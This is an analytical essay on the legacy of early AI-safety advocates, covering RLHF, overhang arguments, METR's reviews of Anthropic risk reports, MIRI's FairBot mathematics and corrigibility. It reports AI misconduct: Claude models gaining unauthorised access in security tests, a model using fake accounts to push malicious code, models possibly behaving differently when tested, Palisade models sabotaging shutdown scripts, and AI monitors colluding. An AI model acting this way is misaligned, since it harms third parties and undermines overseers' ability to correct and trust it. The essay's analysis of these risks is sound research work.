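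The size of the field allows a rough comparison between lost preparation time and the work recruits added. If powerful AI arrives 8 to 16 weeks sooner, a field with 600 technical staff loses about 92 to 185 person-years of preparation. At 4.9 years per recruit, as in the earlier worked example, this cancels the work of 19 to 38 recruits. Using Christiano's estimate, the loss cancels the work of two to nine. Both results leave out the researchers and governments that took AI risk seriously because of ChatGPT, and the harm from having more competitors in the race to build AI.

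Ngo added another piece of evidence in 2026. OpenAI had reported that the people who rated its models preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But Christiano had compared RLHF with supervised learning, and OpenAI mentioned only GPT-3 in the sentence Ngo quotes. Ngo inserted a note saying that this GPT-3 had also had supervised training. The result is strong evidence against Christiano if that is right, but if OpenAI meant ordinary GPT-3, it shows only that teaching a model to follow instructions is better than not teaching it. Beth Barnes, who works at METR, pointed out that the small model had trained on the raters' own preferences, so it may have learned to please those people in particular.

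Habryka and Ngo both cite Sydney, a chatbot that insulted and threatened users after Microsoft added it to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Outsiders believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that a company could not sell a chatbot trained this way. But Sydney also repeated itself a lot, and a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that two earlier models without RLHF hadn't done so. Microsoft may simply have trained Sydney badly.

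A closer comparison is between two versions of GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3. OpenAI trained the first with supervised learning and the next with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. One commenter who had tried the supervised version found ChatGPT much better at conversation, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. If so, both sides are partly right, because RLHF can improve answers to ordinary questions only slightly and still make a company much more willing to release the product.

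Christiano's claim that supervised learning would have done about as well is doubtful, though nobody has refuted it. His claim that somebody would eventually have adopted RLHF is much stronger. He said Schulman would have done it anyway, but Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Habryka reasonably refused to count him as an outsider. The people recruited to safety probably made RLHF arrive sooner, but no one can measure well how much sooner.

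Christiano also thought the main argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train large language models in the first place. This concession helps Ngo's case more than any test of RLHF. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own work, and the 8 to 16 weeks covered only ChatGPT. Neither included Amodei's work on GPT-3 or the founding of another leading AI company.

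### Faster progress now or a sharper jump later

Christiano had another defence that would apply even if RLHF had sped up AI a good deal. He expected that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest in a rush. Researchers call unused potential an "overhang", and Christiano called neglected ideas "dry tinder". If chips, money and good ideas are available but nobody is using them, AI may improve very suddenly once somebody does.

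Suppose dangerous AI requires a training run that costs $10 billion, and the largest run today costs $10 million. If companies increase spending tenfold every two years, they reach dangerous AI in six years, and researchers have the last two years to study nearly dangerous systems, those that cost at least $1 billion to train. Now suppose safety researchers hold progress back for five years, after which companies increase spending tenfold every six months. Dangerous AI arrives after six and a half years, but researchers have only six months with nearly dangerous systems. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen with such systems, so he would prefer the first case.

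The example depends on how much faster spending grows after the delay. If companies then increased it tenfold every year, dangerous AI would arrive after eight years, and researchers would have gained two years overall but lost one at the end. Ngo thinks the simplest assumption is that earlier work lets people do more later, especially if each generation of AI helps build the next. He complains that safety researchers justified speeding up algorithms, investment and public interest in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress.

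The supply of chips was the best candidate for such a limit. Ngo replies that AI has attracted enough money to change that supply, since AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He remembers Sam Altman telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help by reducing an overhang in computing power. He was shocked to hear later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add more computing power.

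Sam Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, defends much of what Ngo attacks, but he calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. If it does, using up spare chips early would not have prevented a sudden jump, and the extra progress would have brought it closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of July 2026 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Christiano was right that researchers learn from working with real systems, but the claim that speeding up AI early makes later progress safer has held up poorly.

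### A history without the early advocates

People who blame the early writers often assume that without them AI would have advanced more slowly and someone would have used the extra time to deal with safety. David Manheim doubts that anyone would have dealt with safety. He has written an imagined history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, no one takes the dangers of general AI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

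In this alternative history, Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models several years late and sell them as dull business software. Nobody pays for much human feedback, because customers can filter out the worst answers themselves. A telephone company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault, and the company responds only with an apology and a new dashboard. Chips have become more plentiful by the time AI companies discover how well larger models work, so they can enlarge their models very quickly. By 2027 they have caught up with the real world, but there has been hardly any safety research and AI agents already run much of the economy.

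Manheim says his story is not evidence, but parts of it can be compared with what happened. Its slow start is plausible because DeepMind, despite ample resources, largely ignored language models until a safety researcher arrived from OpenAI. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but did not at first try hard to build larger versions of it.

The fast finish is harder to believe. Manheim imagines European regulators pressing for deals during the pandemic to spread the most advanced chip-making technology among several manufacturers, which did not happen. Much of the growth in chip production has come from demand for AI. If AI had started late, much of that demand would have come late too, leaving companies with fewer chips for a fast finish. His ending would be easier to believe with evidence that demand from games, phones and ordinary computing would have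 made chip supply grow about as fast.

His claim about weak safety norms has better support. In a comment on *What just happened?*, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 said that staff advised researchers who were asked about extinction to dismiss it as science fiction alarmism and talk about health or climate instead. This changed, and the safety team could publish more, only after months of lobbying inside the company. The commenter credited Leike's early work and the later arrival of Irving and others with helping. If people had to push this hard at a company whose founders feared AI, a company without such founders or staff would probably have done less.

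Chatbot makers would still have wanted well-behaved products, as Christiano's defence of RLHF assumes. But if RLHF was coming anyway, safety researchers deserve little blame for making chatbots popular and little credit for making them more obedient. Another commenter thought defenders of faster AI who claim only the credit were committing a kind of accounting fraud.

### What safety work had delivered by 2026

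Marks told Ngo that things could be worse. Today's AI systems, for example, could do great damage but mostly don't, write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and are somewhat useful for safety research. He thinks the decision to build AI from language models explains much of this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck.

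The best outside evidence comes from METR, which grew out of Christiano's research centre and is therefore partly a product of recruitment. In its second *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that they probably have no hidden, general tendency to pursue harmful goals, and that monitoring would probably catch any remaining problems. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. Its previous rating was very low, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

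Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

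That gives little credit to the people recruited, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would be just as safe if nobody had studied alignment. METR found that alignment work could not yet support the case for safety on its own, not that it had failed. But the models are becoming less limited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

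The review was also fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR much more access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust.

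METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the report of February 2026. METR said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Safety advocates spent years asking laboratories to publish such arguments and let outsiders criticise them. Getting them to do so is an achievement, though it makes risks easier to see and does not by itself reduce them.

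Events in 2026 showed why the distinction matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the cases. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

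Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is familiar from the early writings. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better when the institute and Anthropic investigated, but the two organisations disagreed about whether training had improved the models or the models had noticed they were being tested. Safety researchers can now find and describe such behaviour, but cannot always tell whether they have fixed it.

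Companies might have done some of this work without recruits, because an AI agent that breaks into strangers' computers is bad for business. Raemon, a LessWrong user, argues that safety researchers add little when they help companies with problems that customers and executives can already see. He would rather they work early on problems that are harder to notice. Another commenter replied that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to start fixing it, but not obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. If so, early work on visible problems could still matter.

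### Recruiting one person at a time

Some forum users think the early advocates should have avoided publicity, and that MIRI should have done its research quietly and approached promising people individually. They argue that public warnings reached too many people who misunderstood the problem or wanted power, and that each billionaire who drew the wrong lesson could do great damage. One person who made this argument admitted that the publicity might still help bring about an international ban on building superhuman AI.

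Private contact did not prevent the outcomes critics most regret. DeepMind's introduction to Peter Thiel, Elon Musk's alarm about AI and Amodei's arguments with Yudkowsky all came from face-to-face contact. Any recruiter looking for gifted theorists around 2010 would also have wanted Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF. A recruiter can judge someone's ability and sincerity, but can hardly predict which projects will make AI more powerful.

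Quiet recruiting would also have been slow. Each hour that the Singularity Institute's few employees spent recruiting one candidate was an hour they couldn't spend on research. The Sequences could reach thousands of people without taking more staff time, including some, such as Ramana Kumar, whom nobody in California would have thought to approach. A small private network would have been even narrower than the field that critics already consider too narrow.

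More careful public writing would probably have attracted builders too. The early texts didn't explain how to build a language model, so there were no instructions for a cautious writer to leave out. Builders responded to the claim that superintelligent machines were possible and would matter enormously, and no one can warn about such machines without making that claim. The early writers had more control over what they suggested readers do next. For a time, Yudkowsky's institute itself hoped to build the first safe superintelligence, so readers had some basis for concluding that the right people should build it first.

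## What the technical work contributed apart from recruiting

Apart from recruiting, the early writers contributed some mathematics, mostly from MIRI, and a set of informal ideas about how AI could go wrong, from the Sequences, *Superintelligence* and a few papers. In 2016, reviewers thought MIRI's mathematics was unlikely to make AI much safer. Nobody seems to have used it to build a safer AI system since, though some academics have taken up parts of it. Researchers have made more use of the informal ideas, and now test AI models for behaviour that the early writers predicted, such as resisting shutdown.

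### Programs that prove each other will cooperate

One MIRI result that is fairly easy to follow concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about their own scores therefore both defect, and get 1 point each instead of 2.

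In another version of the game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists had studied this version since the 1980s and knew that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But two such programs will defect against each other even if they differ only in formatting.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced FairBot, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of checking whether the opponent is a copy of itself. FairBot cooperates if it can prove this and otherwise defects. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can exploit it.

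Two FairBots seem to get stuck, because each first needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this. If a proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true", then it can prove *X* itself.

Let *A* mean that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* that the second does, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". The argument then runs as follows:

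1. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will, so □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
2. A proof that both cooperate also proves it of each one, so □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
3. Together these give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *A* and *B*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The last step can feel like cheating, so here is why the theorem holds. Take the sentence *L*: "If there is a proof of *L*, both programs cooperate." Suppose there were a proof of *L*. The system can check proofs, so it could also prove that *L* has one. Together, these would prove that both programs cooperate, and the programs would find that proof and cooperate. Hence, if there is a proof of *L*, both programs cooperate. This is what *L* states, so the reasoning is itself a proof of *L*, and both programs do cooperate.

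*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, examines a program that sounds kinder than FairBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same theorem, two copies of it each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. FairBots avoid this because a proof of defection doesn't trigger anything in their code. Even after a few minutes' discussion, most computer science graduate students wrongly expect programs like FairBot to defect against each other.

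FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different rules of proof. Its main fault is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and score 3. Barasz and colleagues corrected this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

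### Who took up the result

The paper grew out of the early online discussions. LaVictoire writes, in a post also called *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, that it was one of three projects from a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and developed ideas that had appeared on LessWrong. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof about FairBot to Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong user. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that three definitions of FairBot are logically equivalent: one Slepnev had posted, the one in the paper and one by James Payor. If people keep arriving at the same program, someone else would probably have found it if Slepnev hadn't, but perhaps no one would have found it without LessWrong.

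Academics then developed it further. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version of the paper from a workshop at AAAI-14, a large AI conference, and a 2019 article by Critch in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Critch's version of FairBot searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, whereas the original could search forever. Two copies of Critch's version still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

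In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked results of this kind in the proof-checking language Lean. They also proved what happens when a FairBot-like program meets the kinder-sounding one, a question Critch and his co-authors had left open. They then studied agents that know only a little about each other, for example that they come from the same company. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

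Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a danger. If a developer uses one AI to monitor another, the two might do better for themselves by colluding to cover up for each other. The developer may therefore want to limit what each can find out about the other. FairBot was meant to show how rational agents could escape a bad outcome, and twelve years later it also helps explain how this kind of monitoring might fail.

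This is the best evidence that MIRI's mathematics can be useful to people outside MIRI. The evidence is imperfect because several of the researchers also belong to EuroSafeAI, a safety organisation, and may have known the early writings.

The connection to real AI systems is still loose. Nobody can prove what a large neural network will do the way one can for FairBot. Even for FairBot, *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how long the proofs must be before two copies cooperate. Language models can play a version of the game without such proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models write Python programs that read each other's code, and the best models score above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. But the idea of programs that read each other is older than MIRI, so those experiments would have been possible without FairBot.

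### The 2016 review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good MIRI's recent research was. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) split the reviews of four of the five. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote external reviews. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

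Open Philanthropy reported that most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so that case now matters most.

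MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the outside reviews were generally negative. It had predicted this because it thought reviewers would need far more discussion than they had time for. But it expected the same reaction whether or not it had made progress, so the correct prediction isn't evidence that it had.

The review covered only part of MIRI's mathematics. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid judging anything MIRI had done with Christiano, so the reviewers didn't assess Löbian cooperation. They admired one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. A fifth result, logical induction, was too new for outside review. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the statements like stocks and sets prices so that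 no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's mathematics improved within about a year. In 2017 it increased its support for MIRI, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed the finished paper on logical induction very favourably.

A donor who knew many of Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics thought the comparison with an unsupervised student was unfair. The donor argued that MIRI contributed mainly by stating the problems precisely, and that some might then be easy to solve. That is a reasonable defence of work in a new field, but it depends on other people eventually using those statements to solve something.

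Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite its doubts about the research. It thought it might have misjudged the mathematics, but much of its case for the grant rested on MIRI's ideas and recruiting. MIRI had written in depth since 2001 about how to give an AI the right values, when very few others did. It had also inspired or helped other researchers, and Open Philanthropy hoped a grant would bring more technical people into the field.

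### What "largely failed" in 2020

In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's director, wrote that a research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 and mostly kept private had "largely failed" (*2020 updates and strategy*, 2020). The programme was separate from MIRI's work on agent foundations. Its aim was to find a new basis for building advanced AI that would be easier to align than neural networks. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong.

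MIRI continued some work on agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant developed a new way of describing where an agent ends and its environment begins. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel studied how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. But the researchers had largely moved from proofs to probabilities, and so away from FairBot. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that this move partly solved the Löbian obstacle, the old problem of how a system could trust an equally powerful successor. The researchers also lost Löbian cooperation, because it depends on Löb's theorem, as the obstacle does.

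By 2024 MIRI thought the whole field, including its own researchers, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. This admission was broader than the one in 2020. But MIRI's standard was whether anyone would learn to control superhuman AI in time, and other safety research also failed to meet it.

### The 2026 dispute over agent foundations

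Richard Ngo still defends agent foundations. In *What just happened?* he suggests using a theory of intelligence to align the neural networks that companies are building anyway. He thinks MIRI and Christiano overlooked this because they saw such a theory mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch.

Readers of an earlier post in the same series had already argued with Ngo about it. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics, so any such theory would need absurdly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. He is right that a subject can look hopelessly messy until someone understands it, but his examples are all successes, and he granted that some subjects have stayed messy.

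The FairBot paper credits its main result to someone who was more sceptical than Ngo. He called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and saw little connection to aligning the AI systems now in development. He left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. His opinion carries some weight because he enjoys the work and had reason to praise it. It doesn't rule out what Ngo hopes for, since a theory with no use today could become useful later.

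Another reader asked what theory could help people align AI without also helping them build it. Expected utility theory, a mathematical account of rational choice, may have helped researchers think of learning as the pursuit of reward, and so sped up reinforcement learning. Ngo believes better concepts help alignment much more than capabilities, but he admitted he still had to explain why.

The two sides have little evidence to argue over. In *Agent foundations*, a researcher describes spending days reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, without ever feeling the need for an experiment. The powerful agents the theory describes don't exist yet, and the researcher thinks they would be too dangerous to experiment on. Some organisations will still pay for such work. Ngo reports that one, Resolution, offered him a research post in agent foundations, then withdrew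 it for fear that his political opinions would put off other recruits. But more than a decade after FairBot, defenders of agent foundations still talk mostly about what it might do for AI safety in the future.

### From a chess robot to a shutdown script

The informal ideas are easier to connect with present-day AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its makers took special care. Its goal is to win at chess, which it can't do while it is off, so it would resist even without a fear of death. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the argument to nearly any goal. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the 2000s as the period when writers moved from speculation to more rigorous reasoning, often by treating an AI as a rational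 agent that maximises expected value. These writers also settled on more standard names for the problems they found.

MIRI then tried to express the idea mathematically. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 2 to shutting down after someone presses the button, it will try to stop people from pressing it. If shutting down is worth 20, it will try to get the button pressed. Making the two values equal removes both motives, but also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. The paper did not find a complete solution.

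In September 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model learned that going on to the next problem would shut down the computer. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script so they could finish, even though the researchers had told them not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, a model did this up to 97% of the time.

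The result resembles Omohundro's chess robot, but the models may simply have been unsure which instruction to follow. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already examined an earlier version of the test and found that the models stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. In Palisade's later tests, some models resisted despite clearer instructions, though the wording made a large difference.

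*2001: A Space Odyssey* had already shown a computer that kills to avoid being disconnected. Omohundro and Bostrom added the claim that even a dull, harmless task gives a machine a motive to resist shutdown. Palisade's shutdown experiment tests this claim by using maths problems as the task. An engineer who had never heard the argument might have noticed a model editing a shutdown script and reported it as a bug, but would have had less reason to look for it. The early texts probably led researchers to run this kind of test earlier and design it more precisely, although someone would eventually have run one without them.

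The texts may also have affected the models. Companies train language models on online writing, including a lot of discussion of machines that refuse to be switched off. A model could have learned from it how an AI that is about to be switched off is supposed to behave. If so, the early writers helped cause some of what they predicted, and researchers can't easily measure how much by experimenting on a finished model.

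### Technical problems as a way in

Recruits did much of the technical work. Of the six people who wrote the FairBot paper, only Yudkowsky had founded the institute, and the others joined a discussion he had helped to start. If the early writings had recruited nobody, most of this mathematics would not exist. Adding the value of the mathematics to the value of the recruits' careers therefore counts some of the work twice.

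MIRI also used its research to train people. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave it $2.65 million for plans that included research, a summer fellows programme, internships and workshops for computer scientists. Open Philanthropy also provided $150,000 to give programmers and other technical people stipends and guidance for three to six months while they moved toward work on AI risk.

Several people who took part in MIRI's research later did quite different work. Christiano helped write the FairBot paper before he developed training on human feedback. The paper's acknowledgements list Critch, Dewey and Steinhardt. Steinhardt went on to machine learning research and Dewey to grant-making. Three years after the workshop, both helped evaluate MIRI. Kumar, whose paper with Fallenstein had impressed its reviewer, went on to DeepMind. While at MIRI in 2020, Evan Hubinger compared proposals for making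 machine learning systems safe and mentored two newcomers. He now leads safety research at Anthropic. For these people the technical problems were useful training or a way to meet colleagues, even if the solutions never made an AI system safer.

These people did well, but nobody seems to have counted those who tried the problems and gave up. A hard mathematical problem lets a newcomer show ability without a degree or a job in the field. But it selects for people who like proofs, while most safety work now involves experiments on neural networks. Mathematicians who like the problems also may not like the rest of the community. One early research associate joined the institute hoping to work on decision theory and found less mathematics there than he wanted. He also received many emails about saving the world, which he tried to follow while working at Google, and he left later that year.

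The technical papers made the subject somewhat more respectable. A logic journal was willing to publish Critch's theorem, though it would hardly have published an essay about extinction, and Russell, a prominent computer scientist, later worked on the same questions. But the 2016 reviews show that publishing mathematics did not by itself win over computer scientists. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI had often talked about AI risk in ways that made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it.

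Some of what MIRI knew was never in its papers. A participant in one of its decision theory workshops promised to write up an idea from it. He could explain the idea fairly easily at a party but got completely lost when he tried to write it down, and he thought much of MIRI's knowledge was like this. Such knowledge survives only if new people keep joining the discussions where it is shared.

FairBot is now also used for recruiting. Levine wrote *Math for AI safety* to persuade mathematicians to work on the subject, and he begins the mathematical part with FairBot because he finds the theorem so surprising. He ends each section with an open problem that a mathematician can attempt without experience in AI safety. Someone who solves the FairBot problem will have both joined the field and added to its mathematics.
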